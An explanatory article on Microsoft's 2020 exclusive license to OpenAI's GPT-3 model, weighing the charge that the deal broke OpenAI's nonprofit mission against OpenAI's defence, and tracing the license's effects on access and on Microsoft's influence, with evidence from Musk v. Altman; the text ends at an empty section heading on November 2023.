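# OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 license to Microsoft and the dispute over its mission

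## What Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in September 2020

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3, OpenAI's most powerful language model at the time. A language model is a program that continues or answers a piece of text, and GPT-3 could summarize documents, translate, and produce working websites from plain instructions. OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Critics immediately objected that an exclusive deal with one of the world's richest companies broke that promise, and in 2026 a jury in California heard the argument.

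Neither company published the license when they announced it. Outsiders know about its terms from two short announcements, some replies to reporters, and documents that surfaced years later in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk filed in 2024. Microsoft is also a defendant in that case.

### The nonprofit and the capped-profit company

Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman, who later became its chief executive. In their first blog post, they promised to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Fortune). The long-range goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

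Donations could not fund research on that scale. OpenAI's tax returns, published in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017. By March 2019 the company expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. It wanted investors but did not want to owe them all its future earnings.

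OpenAI's solution was a new company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the company, but their returns were capped, so OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company. In *OpenAI LP*, the post announcing the structure, OpenAI (2019) set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

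Investors and employees also signed agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board members could hold stakes at any one time, and only members without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. These rules applied from the first day, whereas the cap would take effect only if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

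In 2019 OpenAI would not tell Kahn what profit cap applied to Microsoft, which was not among the first-round investors. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in the Musk case published by FindLaw, puts the cap at $20 billion, or 20 times Microsoft's $1 billion investment. The cap for OpenAI LP as a whole was "north of $250 billion". In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court filings, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

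### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the $1 billion investment on 22 July 2019. According to their joint press release (Microsoft, 2019), they would build supercomputing technology together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for selling new AI technologies. Kahn pointed out that some of the money was likely to flow back to Microsoft, since OpenAI would be buying computing from its investor.

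In *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI*, OpenAI (2019) called building a product "the most obvious way to cover costs" but said that doing so would mean changing its focus. It intended instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI launched a commercial product eleven months later, but it also kept the idea of licensing, which led to the GPT-3 deal.

Limiting the license to pre-AGI technology was supposed to keep AGI itself from Microsoft. The 36-page contract of 2019, which became public as a trial exhibit, defined AGI much as OpenAI's Charter did. The Verge reproduced the definition in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, objected that a contract which depends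 on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete. The vagueness did not matter for GPT-3, because neither company presented the model as AGI and OpenAI had said it might license pre-AGI technology.

Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse if a license ran against the mission. The court's later account of the contract complicates this. According to the order on FindLaw, Microsoft and both OpenAI entities signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement alongside the investment. Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and would be the only supplier of cloud computing to both entities. The agreement also gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year license to commercialize one OpenAI model, which could not be open source (free for anyone to download and adapt) during that year.

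Brockman's remark is consistent with the contract if OpenAI could choose which model to license. Still, the public wording in 2019 was "preferred partner", and the word "exclusive" in OpenAI's post referred only to cloud services. Readers of the announcements could not have known that OpenAI had already promised an exclusive license for a model.

The investment also gave Microsoft some say over the company. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, lists approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed approval from a majority of the limited partners (the investors), weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so in practice it held a veto. This veto was separate from the GPT-3 license and predated it by more than a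 year.

### GPT-3 and its API

GPT-3 extends a passage by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next and adding it. The predictions depend on 175 billion parameters, numbers adjusted during training, whose final values are called the model's weights. Running or changing the model requires the weights and enough hardware, so anyone without the weights has to ask the holder to run it.

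GPT-3 was over 100 times the size of its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI trained it on an Azure supercomputer that Microsoft had built for the purpose and shown to developers in May 2020, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics processors. Estimates of the training cost ranged from $4.6 million to $12 million, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model*. OpenAI had at first held back the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it in November 2019 after seeing no strong evidence of harm. It had not released GPT-3's weights before the Microsoft deal.

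On 11 June 2020 OpenAI instead opened an API, an interface through which customers send text to a model that stays on OpenAI's servers and get text back. In its launch post, *OpenAI API*, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used a published copy. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused the API, but it could not recall a model once people had downloaded it.

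OpenAI limited access to the API, which opened as a private beta, by request. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that OpenAI would admit only "qualified customers", free of charge for the first two months. Admitted customers could steer the model with a few examples in the prompt, or train it further on their own data through the API. Before an application built on the API went live, OpenAI reviewed how risky and how open-ended it was. Academics had a separate program, which by September had tens of thousands of applicants and a "very limited number" of places.

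### Two announcements of one license

Each company announced the license on its own site on 22 September. Microsoft's blog post was headlined "Microsoft teams up with OpenAI to exclusively license GPT-3 language model". OpenAI (2020) titled its post *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft*, and the word "exclusive" does not appear in it.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote the longer of the two announcements. He called the license a chance to expand Azure "in a way that democratizes AI technology" and wanted the platform to be "available to everyone", naming researchers, entrepreneurs, hobbyists and businesses. Exclusivity seems to conflict with democratization, but the two are compatible if "available" means that anyone may use the technology as a customer while Microsoft and OpenAI keep the technology itself. Scott's post fits that reading, since it describes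 AI as a platform that others build on, much like the personal computer or the internet.

OpenAI's three-paragraph post seems to have been meant mainly to reassure developers. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft would get GPT-3 "for their own products and services" and that the deal had "no impact" on access through the API, which current and future users could keep using as usual. Scott confirmed that OpenAI would continue to offer GPT-3 through its API, so the two posts are consistent. But someone who read only OpenAI's post would have taken the deal for an ordinary license that Google or Amazon might also obtain.

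The two announcements also differ slightly on what Microsoft could sell. OpenAI referred to Microsoft's own products and services, while Scott referred to "advanced AI solutions for our customers". Vice's *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft* took this to mean that Microsoft could offer GPT-3 itself to its customers. Neither announcement makes clear whether Microsoft could resell direct access to the model, in competition with OpenAI's API, or only build it into products such as office software.

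### What was exclusive about it

OpenAI could go on selling access to anyone it approved, so reporters asked the same day what Microsoft had obtained that others could not. In Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI's Astonishing GPT-3 Model*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the license gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", so that it could build the model's capabilities directly into its products. Gizmodo also asked which areas the exclusivity covered, but got no immediate reply. Statt reported the same explanation in The Verge's *Microsoft exclusively licenses OpenAI's groundbreaking GPT-3 text generation model* and concluded that other companies might use GPT-3 through the API, but only Microsoft could draw on the advances inside the model.

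"Code" is imprecise here, because the program that runs a language model is of little use without the weights, which the spokesperson did not mention. Altman was more explicit in a private text message to Musk in October 2020, one of the exhibits on The Verge's list. He wrote that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" and could still release its work itself, giving the API as the example. A usable copy has to include the weights, so Microsoft almost certainly received them, though neither company said so publicly.

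The license was exclusive in that OpenAI agreed to give the model itself to no one else, though OpenAI kept the model and sold access to it. The table shows each party's position under the license. The companies published no list of rights, so the entries on Microsoft's freedom to modify the model and OpenAI's duty to refuse other licensees are inferred from the words "copy" and "exclusive".

| Party | Could do with GPT-3 after the deal | Could not do, or unclear |
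|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hold a copy, study and modify it, build it into its own products | Unclear whether it could resell plain access |
| OpenAI | Keep and improve the model, sell access through the API | License the model to another company |
| API customer | Send text and get text back, adapt the model through the API, build approved products | Download the model, or keep using it if OpenAI withdrew access |
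| Rival company | Apply for the API like anyone else, or train a model of its own | Obtain the code or weights |
| Outside researcher | Apply for API or academic access and study the model's output | Inspect or alter the weights |

The last three rows would have looked almost the same on 21 September. OpenAI had not shared the model before the deal either, and its spokesperson Kelly Sims told Vice that "nothing changes" for users. But rivals lost the prospect of one day getting GPT-3 from OpenAI on terms like Microsoft's.

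### Price, duration and the one-year clause

Neither company disclosed the price. Gizmodo wrote of an "undisclosed sum" and InfoQ noted that the terms were not public. The companies also did not say in their announcements how long the exclusivity would last, whether it covered later versions of GPT-3, or whether OpenAI could still publish the model.

The 2019 agreement may fill some of these gaps. In it, OpenAI promised Microsoft an exclusive license to one model for one year, and fourteen months later Microsoft announced an exclusive license to GPT-3. OpenAI's post also described the GPT-3 license as "part of a multiyear partnership" from the year before. The GPT-3 license therefore probably fulfilled the 2019 promise, but this is an inference. The court's summary of the agreement does not name the model, and the companies could have negotiated separate terms for GPT-3.

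If the inference holds, Microsoft may not have paid separately for the license, because it was part of what Microsoft got for its $1 billion. The exclusivity would have lasted a year unless the companies extended it. Neither announcement gives a starting date, and the companies did widen Microsoft's rights in March 2021. OpenAI also could not have open-sourced GPT-3 during that year. Altman's assurance to Musk that OpenAI could still "release our work ourselves" would then have been true of the API, but not of the weights.

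## The charge that the license broke OpenAI's mission, and the defence

Critics objected within a day. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), published on 23 September, complained in its subheading that a lab meant to benefit humanity was now "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI" and was a for-profit company "for all intents and purposes". OpenAI listed his institute among the few academic partners that already had access to the API, so he was not complaining of being shut out.

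Musk joined the criticism on 24 September in a Twitter thread, which Piedmont Exedra described when it came up at the 2026 trial. A user called @WholeMarsCatalog tagged him and wrote that OpenAI was supposed to "democratize this tech", not give Microsoft an exclusive license. Another user proposed the name ClosedAI. Musk answered: "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." CNN noted that he had stepped down as OpenAI's chairman in February 2018. However, *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), the filing that opened his first lawsuit, states that he contributed to the nonprofit until 14 September 2020, eight days before the announcement.

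These remarks mix three complaints. "ClosedAI" and "the opposite of open" are about openness, MIT Technology Review's subheading is about who benefits, and "captured" is about power. One can accept any of these complaints and reject the others. For example, a closed model might benefit everyone, and an open one might mostly help the few companies with enough hardware to run it.

### How binding the promises were

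OpenAI made its promises in several documents, of which the certificate of incorporation carries the most weight. OpenAI filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015, and California's charity registry keeps a copy with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate "irrevocably" dedicates the nonprofit's property to the purposes it sets out. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, argued that any act threatening those purposes would be *ultra vires*, meaning outside the nonprofit's legal powers. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce the purposes on the public's behalf.

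The certificate binds only the nonprofit, so if GPT-3 belonged to OpenAI LP, a critic who relies on the certificate must argue that the nonprofit failed to use its control over the company. According to the letter Not for Private Gain, OpenAI amended the certificate on 23 April 2020, five months before the license. The purpose quoted in the letter, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", is not in the 2015 text, so the critic must also show that the 2015 wording survived the amendment.

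OpenAI's launch post of December 2015 was a public announcement with no legal force of its own, though a donor might argue that he gave money because of it. The 2018 Charter states principles, which gained some contractual force through investor agreements such as OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Such an agreement protects OpenAI from investors who want higher returns, but it does not obviously give the public any right to enforce the Charter.

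OpenAI also described its plans to the US Internal Revenue Service when it applied for tax exemption in 2016. In ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, the nonprofit lawyer Andrew Steinberg explained that an organization may change such plans if it reports the changes on its annual tax returns, as OpenAI did.

| Document | Force | Does it reach GPT-3? |
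|---|---|---|
| Launch post, 2015 | States aims | Yes, it concerns AI research in general |
| Certificate of incorporation, 2015 | Binds the nonprofit | Yes, if the wording survived the 2020 amendment |
| Application for tax exemption, 2016 | Describes plans, which OpenAI could change | Yes, as evidence of what OpenAI then intended |
| Charter, 2018 | States principles; investors agreed to put them before profit | The promise of benefit concerns AGI; the clause on concentrated power also covers AI short of AGI |

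### Openness

The argument about openness is short:

1. OpenAI promised to share its technology openly.
2. An exclusive license withholds a model from everyone except the licensee.
3. Therefore the license broke the promise.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise. In its original launch post, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI wrote that it would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. This encouragement did not oblige researchers to publish, and the promise about patents did not cover a model's weights.

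OpenAI also wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The copy now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), ends the sentence at "possible". The word "safely" helps the defence because it shows that OpenAI reserved the right from its first day to hold technology back for safety.

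Outsiders understood OpenAI's commitment to openness as more absolute. In the Fortune article *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, Higginbotham (2015) wrote that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Kevin Scott, who announced the license for Microsoft in 2020, had a similar impression in March 2018. In an email that GeekWire found in the court records, he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing".

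The certificate is firmer than the launch post, but it is also qualified. The corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which requires it only to seek, and the certificate does not define "applicable". Musk described the founding bargain as open source limited only by safety, with no secrecy for commercial reasons. The sentence does not make safety the only exception. On the other hand, it would require nothing if any commercial reason were enough to make open source "inapplicable".

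OpenAI's tax application offers more support to critics of an exclusive license. OpenAI told the IRS that it would share its software under open source licenses and make its research freely available "on a nondiscriminatory basis". It added that it had no plans to take part in commercial product development. Giving one company a model while agreeing to refuse all others is discriminatory in the ordinary sense of the word.

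But OpenAI had been publicly retreating from these plans. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission statements in its tax returns and found that the 2018 version dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities". In its Charter that year, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of "safety and security concerns", and it did not give revenue as a reason.

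OpenAI also published a detailed paper on GPT-3, which let others build similar models, as Musk acknowledged in his complaint. It withheld only the model itself, as it had done before the license. The openness charge therefore holds against what OpenAI told the IRS in 2016, but the claim that OpenAI broke a binding rule is much weaker.

### Benefit to all

MIT Technology Review's complaint can be put like this:

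1. OpenAI promised that its work would benefit humanity rather than private owners.
2. The license benefits Microsoft.
3. Therefore the license broke the promise.

The conclusion does not follow, because a deal can benefit both Microsoft and the public. The word "simply" in the subheading supplies the missing premise by implying that nobody else gained, but that is hard to maintain because OpenAI went on selling access to other customers. A more careful critic would claim that the public got less from an exclusive license than it would have from a non-exclusive one.

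The founding texts do not rule out deals with companies. According to the certificate, the nonprofit "is not organized for the private gain of any person", which restricts its purpose but does not stop it from signing a contract that benefits the other side financially. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies". The Charter's promise of benefit is about AGI, and nobody claimed that GPT-3 was AGI. Licensing GPT-3 could break that promise only indirectly, by making OpenAI less able or less willing to share AGI later.

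In 2015 OpenAI described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Willison found the same phrase in its tax return for 2020, the year of the license, and noted that the IRS can use this statement to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission. But in June 2020 OpenAI called its API "a revenue source to help us cover costs", and an organization that sells products to cover its costs does need a financial return. This contradiction dates from the creation of the capped-profit company in 2019, though, and would have existed without the exclusive license.

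### Concentration of power

The charge about power has the best support in the wording of the Charter:

1. OpenAI committed itself not to enable "uses of AI or AGI" that harm people or "unduly concentrate power".
2. GPT-3 is AI, so the commitment covers it.
3. The license gave a company that was already very powerful a capability its rivals could not obtain.
4. Therefore the license broke the commitment.

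The words "AI or" would have no purpose if the clause's opening reference to OpenAI's influence "over AGI's deployment" limited everything after it to AGI. The concern about concentrated power is also older than the Charter. In an April 2016 message in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI to ensure that AI's power was "not controlled by any one company or person". Musk and Altman each drafted an opening for the launch post that warned against concentration, but the published version had only the line about broad distribution.

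The argument is weakest on whether the license would concentrate power "unduly". TechTalks' *The implications of Microsoft's exclusive GPT-3 license*, published on 24 September 2020, described how the license could increase Microsoft's advantage. It estimated that OpenAI's API prices were at least 60 times the cost of running the model. Microsoft would not have to pay those prices, so it could give its customers GPT-3 features for free while a competitor paid the full rate for each request. This would strengthen Microsoft's lead in office software, which it already dominated, but it might weaken Google's lead in search, where Google had 87% of the market and Microsoft's Bing had a little over 6%.

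How much the advantage mattered also depended on how soon rivals could catch up. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told GeekWire that GPT-3 was "not a fundamental advance" but a scaled-up version of existing technology. If he was right, a company with enough money could build its own. Etzioni thought more highly of the model, but he expected Google and Amazon to respond and predicted an arms race. Both views suggest that exclusivity would only delay rivals.

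Musk's word "captured" refers to Microsoft's power over OpenAI. The relevant part of the Charter is OpenAI's promise to minimize conflicts of interest among its stakeholders that "could compromise broad benefit". Musk had already worried about this in September 2016, when Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million on condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. Musk replied that the terms made him feel "nauseous" and that he wanted no contract, so that either side could leave at any time. Microsoft then dropped the condition.

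By 2020 OpenAI had much closer ties to Microsoft. TechTalks called Microsoft its "quasi-owner" and warned that the license would make OpenAI even more dependent. It asked whether exclusivity would extend to later models, who would own user data, and whether Microsoft would influence the price of the API. These were good questions, but OpenAI's dependence came mainly from the 2019 investment and computing contract. The license let Microsoft use GPT-3 but gave it no vote in how OpenAI was run, so on its own it was weak evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

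### The need for money

Domingos gave the main defence in the same GeekWire article. He said OpenAI was "still working to benefit humanity" and had become more commercial to compete with the corporate labs. He said he did not "begrudge them that".

OpenAI's finances support him. The nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI's post replying to Musk's lawsuit (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 shows that its total assets fell from $31 million to $21 million that year. In a July 2017 email, which OpenAI published in a later post on the dispute (OpenAI, 2024), Sutskever estimated that AGI would need up to $10 billion of hardware. Musk himself wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

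The strongest defence is that OpenAI could influence how AGI turned out only if it stayed at the front of the field, as it had argued in the Charter. Staying there cost billions, and the Charter had warned that the mission would need "substantial resources". Donors had given well under $200 million. Microsoft had the money and the computers, and an investor on that scale will want something its competitors cannot buy. OpenAI gave it one model that was not AGI, probably for a limited time, and kept the right to sell access to everyone else. Without the money, a purer OpenAI might have had no influence at all, leaving AGI to Google.

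This is a good argument for taking commercial money, but it justifies exclusivity only if Microsoft would otherwise have invested much less or nothing, which the companies have not shown. Microsoft also got a possible twentyfold return and OpenAI as a cloud customer for its $1 billion, so it had other reasons to invest. Still, a company paying to train a model is unlikely to have wanted Google to receive a copy.

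Domingos added that Microsoft was better set up than OpenAI to license the technology. That is a reason for OpenAI to let Microsoft sell GPT-3, but not a reason to refuse other sellers.

### OpenAI's reasons for selling access

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access through an API: revenue, running costs and control of misuse. It gave them three months before the license, so it did not mean them as a defence of exclusivity, and some work better for that purpose than others.

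OpenAI did need revenue. TechTalks estimated that GPT-3 cost more than $10 million to research and train, and that several dozen customers paying $400 a month would cover only the cost of running it. API sales were therefore unlikely to pay for much research at first, and a large licensee would help. But an exclusive license rules out fees from every other potential licensee. Whether OpenAI gained financially from exclusivity depends on how much extra Microsoft paid for it, which is unknown.

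The cost of running the models does not justify making the license exclusive. OpenAI hoped that hosting GPT-3 on its own servers would bring the technology to smaller organizations. But the companies that lost most from exclusivity were Microsoft's biggest competitors, which could easily have afforded to run a copy.

The need to control misuse is a stronger argument for exclusivity. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI described GPT-3 as much more capable than any earlier language model. OpenAI could not directly switch off an outside copy of the weights if someone used it for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns, and somebody might leak it. Having one outside copy was therefore safer than having several.

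Even so, OpenAI could have limited misuse by turning down other licensees one at a time. An exclusive license requires it to refuse even careful applicants. Concern about misuse is therefore a poor reason to grant Microsoft exclusivity, though it is a good reason to have few licensees.

### What "open" meant to the founders

The most striking evidence for the defence is an email exchange that became public in 2024. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded his co-founders a message from someone who thought that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

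OpenAI published the exchange to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a promise to open-source AGI, and the exchange is convincing on that point. It also weakens Musk's 2020 complaint that the license was "the opposite of open", if he meant that OpenAI had to publish its models.

Sutskever's email is less useful as a defence against other critics, because donors and the public had only OpenAI's public statements to go on, not a private understanding among the founders. His reason for sharing less was also safety, not money. He feared that an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could use open research to build a dangerous AI. He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruitment. In the body of its 2024 post, OpenAI cut the quotation off just before those words.

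The email also doesn't justify an exclusive license. If "open" means sharing the benefits, a deal that reserves some of them for one company needs more explaining. Brockman came close to saying so in March 2016, when he sent Musk a draft answer for a Wired fact-checker. He wrote that OpenAI might not always give away its research, but it would give away the benefits, and it wanted them to go to the world "rather than any one institution". Musk replied, "Sounds good." By the founders' own definition, then, the license should be judged by how much people outside Microsoft could still do with GPT-3.

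## What the license did to access and to OpenAI's independence

Part of the dispute is factual. The sides disagree about whether exclusivity kept GPT-3 from people who would otherwise have had it, and about whether Microsoft gained control of OpenAI. OpenAI was already withholding GPT-3's weights before the deal, so the license is responsible only for later changes in access.

### The queue for GPT-3

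For most people, the obstacle to using GPT-3 was OpenAI's waiting list. By March 2021 more than 300 apps used GPT-3, according to VentureBeat, but new developers still had to apply and wait. OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, almost fourteen months after the license, and said its progress on safeguards had made this possible. Any developer in a supported country could then sign up and start. Cuba, Iran and Russia were among the countries excluded, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI still reviewed apps and prohibited several kinds of output, including adult content and political campaigning.

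Microsoft's conduct suggests that the license did not cause the wait. Its first GPT-3 feature, announced in May 2021, turned plain-English requests into formulas in Power Apps, a tool for building business software. In June its subsidiary GitHub previewed Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. In November Microsoft announced the Azure OpenAI Service, which let its cloud customers use GPT-3 directly. The service showed that Microsoft could resell plain access to the model, although that right may have come from the wider deal of March 2021 rather than the license.

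But Microsoft admitted customers to the Azure service by invitation only. The Next Web's *From Elon's mind to Bill Gate's wallet* (2021) argued that both companies had to restrict access because GPT-3 tended to produce hate speech and misinformation without strict filters. Microsoft did not make the service generally available until January 2023, so for more than a year GPT-3 was harder to get from the exclusive licensee than from OpenAI. Microsoft restricted access even though it had a copy of the model and a commercial reason to sell it widely, so a second or third licensee would probably have done the same.

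In January 2024 OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models. Customers had to move to newer ones, and outside researchers could no longer repeat their experiments on the model they had studied. Publishing the weights would have prevented this. A non-exclusive license would have helped only if another licensee had kept the old model running.

### Open models of the same size

Other groups used OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 to try to build an equivalent model and publish it. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that formed in July 2020, released three progressively larger models. Meta and BigScience, an international research project coordinated by the company Hugging Face, were the first to publish models as large as GPT-3.

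| Model | Developer | Weights released | Parameters | Who could use the weights | Months after the license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Anyone, for any purpose | 6 |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone, for any purpose | 9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone, for any purpose | 17 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers, non-commercially | 19 |
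| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone, except for a list of banned uses | 22 |

Researchers waited 19 months after the license for an open model of GPT-3's size, and businesses waited 22. By then, OpenAI's customers had moved on to versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions better, so the open models were less useful despite being the same size.

Most of this delay would have happened without the license. OPT-175B came out about 23 months after the API opened in June 2020, and the license came three months into that wait.

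The license could have delayed the release of GPT-3's weights if OpenAI would otherwise have relented, as it did with GPT-2, whose full weights it published about nine months after announcing the model. On the same schedule, GPT-3's weights would have come out around the end of February 2021. If the one-year ban on open-sourcing applied to GPT-3 and began when the license was announced, it would have delayed the release by about seven months, to September 2021. But OpenAI did not publish the weights then either. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyer argued at the 2026 trial that the company had stopped open-sourcing so as not to speed up its competitors. That would have been reason enough to withhold the weights without a ban from Microsoft.

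The license did not delay well-funded rivals for long. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, began offering a model with 178 billion parameters in August 2021, less than eleven months after the license. Pedro Domingos had called GPT-3 a scaled-up version of existing technology, and the speed of the imitations supports his view.

### Who could have run the weights

OpenAI had argued that few besides big companies could use a published copy. The claim can be checked with some arithmetic. In the usual format each of GPT-3's parameters takes up 2 bytes, so the weights alone occupy

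175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 billion bytes, or 350 GB.

The A100, Nvidia's leading AI processor in 2020, launched with 40 GB of memory. Holding GPT-3's 350 GB of parameters therefore took at least nine A100s, not counting the memory needed for the text being processed. A standard server held eight, so a user would have needed two servers, which Nvidia sold for about $199,000 each.

This rules out nearly all individuals and many small companies, at least as owners. By contrast, GPT-J's 6 billion parameters take up 12 GB, which fits on a single high-end gaming card. Later techniques stored large models at 1 byte per parameter. At that size, GPT-3 would take up 175 GB and need five processors.

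Renting servers was much cheaper than buying them. From November 2020 Amazon rented servers with eight A100s for about $33 an hour, so two servers cost roughly $1,600 a day. A university group could have afforded a week of experiments on the model's internals, which the API did not allow. Training the model further would have cost more, because training needs several times as much memory as running the model.

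OpenAI's argument also leaves out people who would never have run the model themselves. If the weights had been public, any cloud company could have hosted the model and sold access, and a small business could have picked the cheapest or least restrictive host. The same would have been true, to a lesser degree, if OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 to Amazon and Google as well as Microsoft. Exclusivity probably did reduce access for these customers, though nobody can say how much cheaper GPT-3 would otherwise have been. They had one supplier in the first year and two after that, with no other host of the same model competing on price or rules.

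### How Microsoft's rights grew

By 2023 Microsoft had much more than the one-year license to a single model that OpenAI had promised it in 2019. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, went through the three investments, of 2019, 2021 and 2023, when he testified at the trial in May 2026. As Piedmont Exedra reported, Microsoft put in $13 billion in total and obtained:

- an exclusive license to develop commercial products from OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the right to sell it too
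- OpenAI's "know-how", and the right to place 20 full-time Microsoft employees inside OpenAI
- a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology
- income from OpenAI's cloud bills, a share of its profits and a return on the investment itself

In 2020, TechTalks asked whether exclusivity would extend to later models, and it did. That doesn't mean the GPT-3 license caused the extensions, since each came with a new contract and new money. But critics who saw the license as a first step were right that exclusivity would expand.

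Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI at a meeting in October 2020, according to notes that GeekWire found cited in a court order. Nadella said they needed to think about Musk's point of view. Four months later, during talks on the second investment, Altman emailed Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies closed that deal in March 2021, for up to $2 billion, and did not disclose it until January 2023.

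The prospect of the next investment also shaped what OpenAI worked on. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million of revenue. According to her deposition, Altman told her that OpenAI had to reach that goal to keep Microsoft's investments coming. OpenAI responded by building up its sales to businesses. This is some of the best evidence for the charge of capture, but the influence it shows came from OpenAI's need for another $10 billion and had little to do with the license.

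Altman answered the charge by saying that OpenAI still decided what to sell. Asked at the trial what rights Microsoft would have if OpenAI chose not to commercialize AGI, he replied that Microsoft could commercialize only to the extent that OpenAI did, alone or with other partners. If OpenAI held back some research for safety reasons, he said, "Microsoft doesn't get that either" (KTVU published the exchange). This is an important limit for a mission about safety, but it protects the public only if OpenAI is willing to hold a product back, and the revenue target gave it a reason not to. Altman was also describing the terms as they stood in 2026, which may differ from those of 2020.

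Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" because it could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. In an April 2022 email described by GeekWire, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He had good reason to want exclusivity. In the early 1980s IBM had licensed the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft without getting exclusive rights, and Microsoft then sold the system to IBM's competitors and outgrew IBM.

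His testimony also helps answer whether Microsoft would have invested without special rights, which OpenAI's defence left open. He said that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. Access need not be exclusive, but the IBM email suggests that he also cared about exclusivity.

### The crisis of November 2023

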